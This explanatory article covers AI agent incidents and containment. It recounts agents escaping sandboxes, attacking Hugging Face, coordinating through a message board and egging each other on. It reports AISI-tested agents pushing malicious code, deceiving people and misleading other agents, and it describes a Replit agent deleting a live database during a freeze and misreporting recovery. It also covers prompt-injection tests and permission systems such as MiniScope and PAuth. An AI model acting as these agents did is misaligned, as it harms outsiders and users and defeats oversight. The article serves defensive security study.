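OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a virtual machine. It had good reason to, because agents had also broken out of containers and taken control of the host machines. But virtual machines alone would not have kept the agents off the internet, because an agent in a microVM could have sent the same requests to the package service.

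**Two layers of network isolation** apply, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, the group of machines that run the sandboxes. The cluster's controls are independent of the sandbox's, so they should still work if an agent takes over the machine that enforces its sandbox's rules. OpenAI has also added controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening a new route out. But if both layers permit the same faulty service, both will let the agent through.

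**Supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. This most directly addresses what went wrong in July. Isolating a service limits what an agent can reach after taking it over, and restricting a service limits which requests it accepts. Replacing or removing a service closes the route completely, but the sandboxes then need another source of packages.

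High-risk work at OpenAI can no longer reach the internet directly or through another system. If it needs web content, it can use only a service that provides stored copies. OpenAI lets other research fetch live pages through the same service, case by case. This shared service is now the only system between high-risk work and the internet. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to make unauthorised changes on an outside site, so the service will need much tighter restrictions than the cache had then.

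OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, sets the goal that breaking into one workload or one supporting service should not by itself open the internet or another internal network. This goal is sensible because it assumes that some part will fail. It is harder to tell from outside whether the new design meets it. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack the design regularly, which is a much more relevant test than a review on paper. Its August publications describe this testing but don't give results. At that time, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, and other work was still waiting for upgrades.

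OpenAI also changed how it monitors its agents. Before the incident, it had monitors that read the reasoning its models write as they work, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June nobody had stopped the test. Under the new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

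### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

AISI was testing agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into to retrieve protected data. It ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

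In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

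Mythos 5's actions included trying to get malicious code into a public software project, deceiving real people, planting text meant to mislead other AI agents, and leaving help for agents in other runs. GPT-5.6 Sol used outside accounts and services that the test did not cover. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI states that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's systems, so the test provides little evidence of how strong the virtual machines were. The agents had little reason to attack them, because they already had the internet connection that OpenAI's agents had to break out to get. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic later examined eight other runs and found that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. This is compatible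 with AISI's statement if the evaluation computer was the machine inside the sandbox.

People outside the institute limited the harm. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases further harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

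Willison (2026) was most surprised that AISI had run such agents with no network sandboxing, and found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off as well. That criticism seems fair. AISI replies in part that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged an open connection acceptable for earlier models, and writes that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. Closing the connection completely would also have a drawback, because an agent that cannot download ordinary tools may look less dangerous than it is.

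Nobody had set up live monitoring for this evaluation. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and published its report on 4 August.

AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely they would be elsewhere. It does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far the agent believed that everything was part of the exercise. AISI's own choices about the set-up also made the behaviour possible. The tested configurations are not commercially available.

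In its report, AISI promised fine-grained network controls for the cyber ranges and said its staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It also planned monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the meantime. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

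A tester can also leave a connection open by mistake. In its account of the AISI test, OpenAI (2026) describes a separate case at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the test began would probably have exposed the mistake.

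### Tasks without a permitted solution

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI links its agents' behavior to persistence. The agents rarely gave up, and they turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on a task. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to find and use the message board. Training seems to have made this worse, because models were sometimes rewarded for completing a task by getting around the limits of their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken. OpenAI found that probing of these limits became more common during part of the training of the main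 model involved, an internal research model that it never planned to release.

The figures do not show how much of the behaviour came from difficulty alone, because hard tasks take longer and an agent that works longer has more chances to come across somebody else's message. The agents also had another reason to keep going. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but after reading about the test online they believed the marking would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the marking did not check this, so they gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

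At AISI, the testers had accidentally made some tasks unsolvable within the rules, because the prompts prohibited access to a network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to use the prohibited network in 7 of 10 such runs. That network was part of the simulation, and these are not the same 10 runs in which agents acted on the real internet. Faulty prompts cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs an agent acted against outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

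The prompts named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI they included no instructions on how the agents could use the open internet. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

A sandbox can make a task impossible. On 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but the network rules blocked it from opening them. The task was unrelated to hacking, and OpenAI had not meant to make it impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get internet access through the package service, and failed. An operator who tightens a sandbox should therefore expect more attempts to get around it, at least from agents that have no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI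 is now training its models to recognise broken tasks, and to ask for clarification or stop.

### Why a lower rate is not a boundary

After the incident, OpenAI ran what it calls preliminary experiments to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The baseline used the light, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models. With the program and standing instructions that customers get in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of that baseline. Because the experiments changed the program and the instructions together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the instructions alone.

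A hundredfold reduction in how often agents try something is valuable, but it doesn't show that they can't do it. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in five would attack an outside system under the light instructions. At 1% of that rate, one run in 500 still would, or about 18 runs if OpenAI ran all 898 tasks ten times each. With a shared message board, one successful run might be enough to help the others succeed.

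The rate also depends on what the model reads. One agent at OpenAI recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was probably outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first one continued. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part, so the models' training clearly had some effect. A firewall, however, would have applied the same rules regardless of the go-ahead.

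A rate from one set of tasks also does not apply to another. Mythos 5 broke an explicit rule in most of the runs where obeying it meant failing. OpenAI measured its reduction with different models and instructions, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that an operator should not expect an instruction to work equally well on every task. In November, the Australian government cautioned in *Securing AI testing environments* against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

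A firewall can fail too, as OpenAI's sandbox did, and then every agent that learns how to get past it can do so. Good instructions reduce the number of agents that try. They can also discourage agents from doing harm that the network rules permit, such as sending messages to real people, as AISI's agents did over an open connection.

Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of the AISI incident on 23 October. Both found that newer models did far less of this than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If they did recognise it, tests would understate how often they would do this in ordinary work.

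## A deleted database and a deleted inbox

The agents in the July 2026 tests were trying to break into computers, but most agents do ordinary work. In two widely reported accidents, one agent doing such work deleted a company's live database and another deleted a researcher's email. Both agents used valid access, without escaping a sandbox or stealing a password, and both had received instructions that ruled out what they did.

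### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is a service where people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than a week building an application there. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

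Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a 20 July post, which NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this "should never be possible". Development is where programmers try out changes, and production is the version that customers use.

Most other details come from Lemkin. The Stack points out that he did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that a quickly built test project should be called "production".

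The agent's own explanation, that it panicked when its database queries came back empty, is weaker evidence because a model composes such an account afterwards and can easily get it wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 20 July, he complained that the agent had again broken a freeze, in their first exchange of the day.

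According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that development and production shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent needed permission to change the database to build the application. Lemkin had imposed the freeze only through his messages to the agent, which included eleven warnings in capital letters.

### Separate databases for development and production

Within days, Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. It can usually read live data through a read-only copy. This limit applies even if the agent forgets an instruction to freeze changes.

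The agent's work can still affect the live database when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies the structural changes the agent made in the development database, such as deleted tables. Before applying them, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. If the agent renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost. Users may read this approval prompt more carefully than the frequent prompts about shell commands, because it appears only at publication and concerns specific data.

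The rule covers the production database that Replit manages. A user can connect an application to an outside database instead, and the agent may then use that database's login to change live data. The agent also writes the program that uses the live database after publication, so a mistake in it could still delete records.

Replit also improved its recovery tools and announced a planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. An ordinary rollback does not restore the production database, so Replit directs users to a separate tool that returns the database to an earlier point in time.

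A sandbox would have made little difference to Lemkin's accident. Process isolation can stop a command from changing files on the host, but a database changes its own records when a client with a valid login sends a command. Claude Code's shell sandbox might have unintentionally blocked the connection, because most database clients ignore its proxy, but then the agent could not have worked on the database at all. A microVM would have protected the host but let the delete command through over a permitted connection. Wasm would have allowed the deletion if the host function could run any database command, but not if it could only add a single record.

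A database rule could have prevented the deletion. Most databases let an administrator create a login that can read a table but not delete from it. Such a rule would have been hard to use while there was only one database, because the agent needed to change tables for its work and the database had no way to distinguish an experiment from a change to live data. Putting experiments and live data in separate databases made a simple rule possible.

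### Summer Yue's inbox

IronClaw's developers modelled it on OpenClaw, an agent that can work with its user's email. Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program around the model replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. Her posts, which Willison reproduces, include a screenshot of the agent's commands. One was labelled as moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a list to keep.

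At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, Yue told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

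OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, now halts the agent when it receives certain phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had sent (OpenClaw, 2026). The program recognises these phrases itself, so stopping no longer depends on the model's judgement. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so Yue's other attempt, "Stop don't do anything", might still fail.

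When OpenClaw serves a single trusted user, it runs commands on the host without approval prompts by default. That user can change the settings to require approval for every command or to allow only listed commands. Requiring approval for every command would have made the agent wait, as Yue wanted, but it would also have interrupted her for every search of the inbox. One careless approval could still have had the same result, because a single command can delete hundreds of messages.

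A process sandbox or a microVM would have protected the other files on Yue's computer, but not the emails, which were on Google's servers. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with network rules. The addresses it allows by default include GitHub and Telegram but not Gmail, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). With NemoClaw, the agent would have had to ask before connecting to Gmail, and Yue would have had to agree for it to review her inbox. It could then have deleted emails over the same connection, unless another rule allowed only requests that read data. A Wasm mail tool would have prevented the accident if its host functions could list and read messages but not delete them, and if the agent had no other access to the mailbox.

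Restricting the agent's access to the mailbox would have been simpler. Google lets users give a program read-only access to Gmail, and the agent only needed to read email to make suggestions. Without permission to delete email, the agent could not have deleted any after losing the instruction.

The agent would have needed more access once Yue had approved its suggestions. Gmail's permission to move messages to the trash covers the whole mailbox, so limiting the agent to the messages she approved would require a separate program to check each deletion against her list. This limit would be a business-task boundary because it depends on what Yue decided, not just on the type of operation.

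### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

An instruction changes which tool calls a model is likely to make, but the program that runs those calls doesn't check them against the instruction. An enforced limit is a check that a call has to pass, either in that program or in the database or mail service. The result of that check doesn't depend on what the model has read or forgotten.

An agent can break an instruction that is still in its context. Lemkin's warnings may well have still been in context when the agent deleted the database, and Mythos 5 broke explicit rules in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Preserving instructions during compaction would therefore solve only part of the problem.

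A summary can also make an agent believe it has permission it never received. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (September 2026) reports tests of agents that acted on written memories. In financial tasks under pressure, agents took unauthorised actions in 7.1% of cases when the memory was free text written in one go, and in 25.9% when it was free text updated in steps. With a structured format, the rates were 9.4% and 53.3%. Finance was the only one of the three fields tested in which pressure clearly raised the overall rate. A long session that is compacted several times resembles the memories updated in steps, so it may carry a similar risk.

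Enforced limits are less flexible than instructions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that real systems cannot narrow permissions to single tasks, although MiniScope and PAuth try to do this by deriving permissions from the user's task. When permissions are broader than the task, only instructions keep the agent within it.

### How often agents overstep an instruction

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents keep to instructions when nothing enforces them. Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of runs.

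They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised, and expanded these into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. A run counts as overstepping if the agent takes any of the listed actions, even if this does no harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer but also uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

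Every task puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. The instruction may be vague, or a forbidden shortcut may be quicker than the proper method. Some tasks involve so much material that the agent loses track of an early detail about its limits, much as happened with Yue's inbox. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure is malicious text such as a prompt injection.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the unauthorised actions, and made sure the agent could complete each task without overstepping. A model playing the user refused permission for such actions if the agent asked. Another model judged the runs. In 97 of 100 cases, a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on whether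 the agent had overstepped.

The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, reasoning effort and program. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing a task doesn't show that an agent kept to its limits. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when they encountered malicious text (17.6%), so protecting them against prompt injection would leave much of the problem in place.

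Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not explain the lower rate, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked and overstepped, it asked only after overstepping.

### Why 19.2% does not apply to ordinary use

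Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. That holds for tasks like theirs, but probably not for everyday work, because they built every task around a pressure known to cause trouble and many everyday requests involve no such pressure. The original cases also came from public reports, which tend to cover striking failures. Many real systems would have blocked some of the unauthorised actions.

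Other features of the study could make the rate too low. The researchers counted only the actions on their lists, so an agent could overstep in other ways without being counted. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 steps, and an agent that works for hours has more chances to overstep and may go through compaction several times. For long jobs, the real rate could be higher or lower than 19.2%.

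The study also ran 30 of the tasks three times each with every combination of model, effort and program. The agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs for 24.3% of these pairings of task and combination. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% chance, that share would have been about 47%. The same agents seem to overstep on the same tasks, so a company could learn more about its own risk by testing its agent on its own work than from the average.

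## MiniScope and PAuth, which derive permissions from the user's task

The agents that overstepped in 19.2% of runs had only instructions to restrain them. MiniScope and PAuth are research systems that create enforced limits for each task, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. MiniScope works out which of a service's existing permissions the agent's plan requires. PAuth authorises single operations with particular values, such as a payment of $300 to one account.

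MiniScope and PAuth respond to the shortcomings of OAuth, the usual way to give a program access to an online account without giving it the password. The service issues the program a token that carries one or more scopes. A scope is a permission that the service's developers defined in advance, such as reading calendar events. It covers a fixed list of methods, the operations a program can request. When a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude, the assistant requests its scopes once and keeps them for later tasks.

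### MiniScope's permission hierarchy

Services already group their methods into scopes by function and sensitivity. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes these scopes from each service's public documentation and arranges them in a hierarchy. If scope B contains every method in scope A and some others, B goes above A. When several scopes could go directly above A, MiniScope picks the one with the fewest methods. The researchers treat scopes with more methods as more sensitive.

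Google Calendar's 37 methods and 17 scopes form a single tree, with full access to the calendar at the top. The scopes' names don't reliably show where they rank. Permission to read events in general ranks below permission to read only public events, because the scope for public events covers more methods. Counting methods doesn't account for how much data a program can reach, so MiniScope treats access to all events as the narrower permission.

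### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Picking the narrowest scope for each method in the plan can fail for Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods fall under more than one branch of the tree. For example, a program can look up a calendar's basic details with either a calendar-details scope or a general read-only scope. If the plan also reads events, the general scope may be better or worse than two narrow ones.

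MiniScope settles this with an integer linear program, here an optimisation problem in which every choice is yes or no:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{cost}(v)\, x_v$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_{v:\ \mathrm{subtree}(v)\, \cap\, S_i \neq \emptyset} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i, \qquad x_v \in \{0,1\}$$

$V$ is the set of the service's scopes. $x_v$ is 1 if MiniScope selects scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{cost}(v)$ reflects the number of methods that $v$ permits. $S_i$ is the set of scopes that would authorise the $i$-th call in the plan, and $\mathrm{subtree}(v)$ is $v$ together with all the scopes below it. MiniScope minimises the total $\mathrm{cost}(v)$ of the selected scopes while covering every call, either with a scope that authorises the call or with a broader scope above it. For permissions the user has already granted, it fixes $x_v$ at 1 and minimises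 the total $\mathrm{cost}(v)$ of the scopes it adds.

The selection with the lowest score can be more dangerous than the alternatives. By default, a scope's score is the number of methods it allows, so a scope with one method that deletes everything scores lower than a scope with five methods that only read. Developers can substitute a different score. The scores of the selected scopes are added together, so a method that two of them share counts twice. As a result, one broad scope can score lower than two narrow ones that together allow less.

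A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique, and describes a case in which either of two permissions would be enough, neither allows everything the other does, and Microsoft rates them as equally sensitive. A method based on counting can still pick one of them, but that does not make it the safer choice.

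### Enforcement outside the model

MiniScope sits between the agent and the services, and the agent starts with no permissions. In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to reply to the latest email about next week's event and say that Friday works. The agent plans to list the messages and open one. MiniScope calculates that these steps need read-only access to Gmail and prompts the user to grant it. The user can allow this access once, for the session or always, or refuse it.

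Once the user agrees, MiniScope gives the agent a session token, which the agent attaches to every call. A permission checker looks up what the token allows and, if that covers the call, forwards it to Gmail with the user's credentials. The agent never holds those credentials, so it cannot obtain them by submitting a harmless plan and then use them for something else.

The email contains an injected instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds a deletion to its new plan, so MiniScope now asks for full access to Gmail so that the agent can send and delete messages. The user refuses, and the task ends without a reply.

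The user still has to make the decision that the software enforces. They must notice one unwanted word in a permission request that also covers the reply. Claude Code users approved 93% of their permission prompts. Someone who had chosen "Always allow" for full access in an earlier task would not have seen a prompt. MiniScope would have asked Summer Yue before the agent could delete anything from her inbox, unless she had permanently allowed deletion while trying out the agent.

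### MiniScope's tests

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to generate about 2,600 requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. Some requests needed one method and some needed several, and 170 involved more than one application.

Zhu and colleagues then compared MiniScope's solver with five language models. Each model received the agent's plan and a list of which scopes authorise which methods, and had to choose the least-privileged scopes that covered the plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the optimum in 70–83% of cases, while two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so in 20–34%. The stronger models rarely chose too little access but often chose too much. On requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more methods than MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3's allowed more than twice as many.

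No model can outperform the solver in this comparison, because the solver's own answer is the standard. The prompt asked the models for the least privilege without explaining that MiniScope measures it by counting methods. Some choices counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable by another measure, and today's models would probably make fewer of them. But the selections that lacked a permission the plan needed were real failures.

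Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their listed functions needed.

| Connector | Methods its permissions allowed | Methods allowed by the least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
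| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading emails but requested permission to change and delete them. OpenAI may have changed the connector since.

MiniScope made the agent 1–6% slower than it was with no controls. For requests that involved several applications, the agent took 5.2 seconds instead of 4.9, not counting the time users need to answer prompts. When GPT-5 chose the permissions instead, the same requests took 20.5 seconds and cost about 6 cents more each.

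The researchers simulated three months of Gmail use with four kinds of user to estimate how often MiniScope would prompt them. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the user. One simulated user, a language model told to be careful about security, had to answer a quarter as many prompts under MiniScope as when the agent needed approval for each method separately. MiniScope needs fewer prompts because one approval covers every method in a scope. No real people took part, so the simulation cannot show whether users would read the prompts.

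In their evaluation, the researchers did not count how many attacks MiniScope blocked or how many actions it blocked wrongly. They base their argument for its security on its design, in which no call can reach a service without a permission that covers it.

### How PAuth turns a request into an expected call

*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent may be malicious and leaves the checking to the services the agent calls. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to look up the balance of a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

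The user signs the text of the request so that the agent cannot change it, and the agent sends the signed text to both banks. At Chase, a language model writes a short program that would carry out the whole task. The program can call only the available tools and a few helper functions, and it can contain conditions but no loops. Ordinary software then removes everything that the payment does not depend on. What remains is the "NL slice" (NL stands for natural language), a symbolic description of the call that Chase should expect:

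```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The slice gives a name to the Citi balance, states the condition for the payment, and specifies the payer, recipient and amount. It contains no number for the amount because nobody knows the balance yet. Citi derives its own slice, which describes the expected request for this user's balance.

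### Binding a value to its source

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns an "envelope", a data structure that pairs a value with the expression that produced it. Here the value is 1,200 and the expression is `Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")`. Citi signs the envelope, so the agent cannot alter either part. The agent then asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars, states that this amount is the Citi balance divided by four, and attaches Citi's envelope.

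Chase verifies Citi's signature and takes the balance of 1,200 from the envelope. It checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and compares the result with the amount in the request. It also checks that the payer, the recipient and the stated source of the amount match its slice. Chase doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at 300, because it has recalculated the amount from the balance that Citi signed.

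Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent request a transfer of 301 dollars, or name John as the recipient. The call no longer matches the slice, so Chase asks the user a question about that specific payment, such as "Do you want to transfer 301 dollars to Citi?" That is much easier to judge than whether an agent should have permission to make transfers.

An OAuth token for transfers would have allowed all of these payments, because such a token typically permits any amount to any recipient. Anyone who obtains the token can also use it. Sharma and colleagues argue that Chase could not solve this by defining narrower scopes, such as separate ones for small and large transfers, because the number of scopes grows exponentially with the number of values to restrict, and no fixed scope can express "a quarter of the Citi balance".

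MiniScope has the same limit, since it can choose only among the scopes a service offers. If Chase had one scope for all transfers, MiniScope would request it for this task, and the payment to John would go through.

To achieve its precision, PAuth requires every participating service to run a language model and exchange signed envelopes, whereas MiniScope can work with a service that has made no changes to support it. Citi and Chase also see the full text of the request, and Chase learns the user's Citi balance. Sharma and colleagues suggest that only highly sensitive sites adopt PAuth in full. For moderately sensitive sites, a company could run a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and applies PAuth's checks to its own users' agents.

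### PAuth's tests

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated services for banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, and added five shopping tasks. They ran 100 normal tasks, then repeated them with 634 malicious calls inserted, such as a transfer of 10,000 dollars to a stranger. They forced the agent to make these calls, so the test measures the permission check, not the agent's resistance to attack.

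PAuth blocked all 634 malicious calls and none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the programs for all 100 tasks, and GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote correct programs for the subsets they received. Each participating service has to pay separately to generate the code, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. The original paper reports no test of a rival system on the same tasks. A revised version also reports perfect results on AgentDojo and on a separate installation of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. All the services in these tests were simulated.

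It is more surprising that PAuth blocked no legitimate calls than that it let no malicious ones through. Once the slices are right, a transfer to a stranger cannot match them, and the check involves no language model. Letting every legitimate call through requires a correct program for each of the 100 tasks, so that result depends partly on which tasks were chosen. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks suit language models, because they contain little ambiguity, provide every necessary tool and do not depend on an earlier conversation.

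### Enforcement with hand-written permissions

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested permission enforcement separately from the models' choices. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, in which they read text containing a malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded the next action each model chose, then submitted the same action under a broad token and under three kinds of task-scoped permission.

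With the broad token, harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. With task-scoped permissions, no harmful actions went through, and the service did not refuse any permitted request. The narrower permissions did not make the models harder to mislead, since each action was identical under all the permissions. After a refusal, the models then did something safe in 54% to 100% of cases, though Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished the user's task.

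These permissions were correct because a person had written them for each scenario in advance. The experiment therefore supports the enforcement approach that MiniScope and PAuth share, but it does not test whether software can derive the right permissions from a request.

### Vague requests

MiniScope receives a plan from the agent and fits permissions to it without interpreting the user's request, so if the request is vague, the agent has already decided what it means. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that the plan itself may be needlessly intrusive. In their example, an agent preparing a report from approved records could process them on the user's own computer, or it could retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. If the agent proposes the outside service, MiniScope will find the least privilege for that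 plan, and the user will never hear about the local option. This is likely to happen in practice because, according to Parkinson and colleagues, agents often choose an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

PAuth uses a language model to interpret the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises this step in existing systems, which usually turn natural language into rules with a single, unvalidated model call. The paper would require the text and the rules to allow the same actions in every situation the system could reach. PAuth does not meet this standard and instead treats the server's model as a trusted component.

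One of PAuth's test tasks shows how a reasonable program can fail to do what the user meant. The user asks the agent to refund the 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The program looks for a recent incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and sends 10.00 back to whoever made it. Nothing in the program identifies the friend. If a colleague had paid the user 10.00 for lunch on the same day, the refund might go to the colleague, and the bank would accept it as what the task implied.

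Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem from authorisation and also occurs in contracts between people. They also argue that model errors should rarely do harm, because PAuth blocks everything that lacks a matching rule, so an error is much more likely to block a legitimate call than to allow a malicious one. When a call is blocked, the user only has to answer one precise question.

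This argument is persuasive for random errors but not for the refund, where the bank's program is a plausible reading of the request. An agent that reads the request the same way will make a matching call, so the user won't be asked anything.

For requests that refer back to an earlier conversation, the PAuth paper proposes that the agent write a self-contained version for the user to confirm. One careful confirmation per task seems better than dozens of approval prompts. But the agent writing this version is one that PAuth otherwise treats as untrusted, and it may have read malicious text during the conversation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader slice than the user intended. The user would have to notice the difference when confirming the request.

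### Needs discovered midway

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls a task open if the criteria for a valid action are still unclear while the task runs. Fixing the failing test from the earlier example is an open task because the agent learns what to change only as it works.

PAuth can handle information that arrives later if the user has said in advance what to do with it, as with the Citi balance. Its programs can contain conditions, so the payment may depend on a number unknown at the start. But the services write these programs before the agent has read anything, so a program for "fix the failing test" could not name the right file. The edit would match no slice, and the user would have to approve it. If the model cannot produce a valid program, PAuth authorises no calls.

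The main tests removed some of this difficulty. A few AgentDojo tasks keep part of their instructions in a file the agent must open first, and Sharma and colleagues moved those instructions into the request. An everyday request such as "pay the bill in this file" would be harder, because the amount and the recipient come from a document someone else wrote. The researchers call PAuth a long-term vision and list using it in ordinary conversations as future work.

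MiniScope handles new information better because the agent can submit a new plan whenever it learns something, as it did after opening the email. The user gets another prompt each time a plan needs more access. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a call not covered by the initial authorisation becomes a pending proposal. Trusted software or an isolated language model can approve the proposal, but text from a tool cannot.

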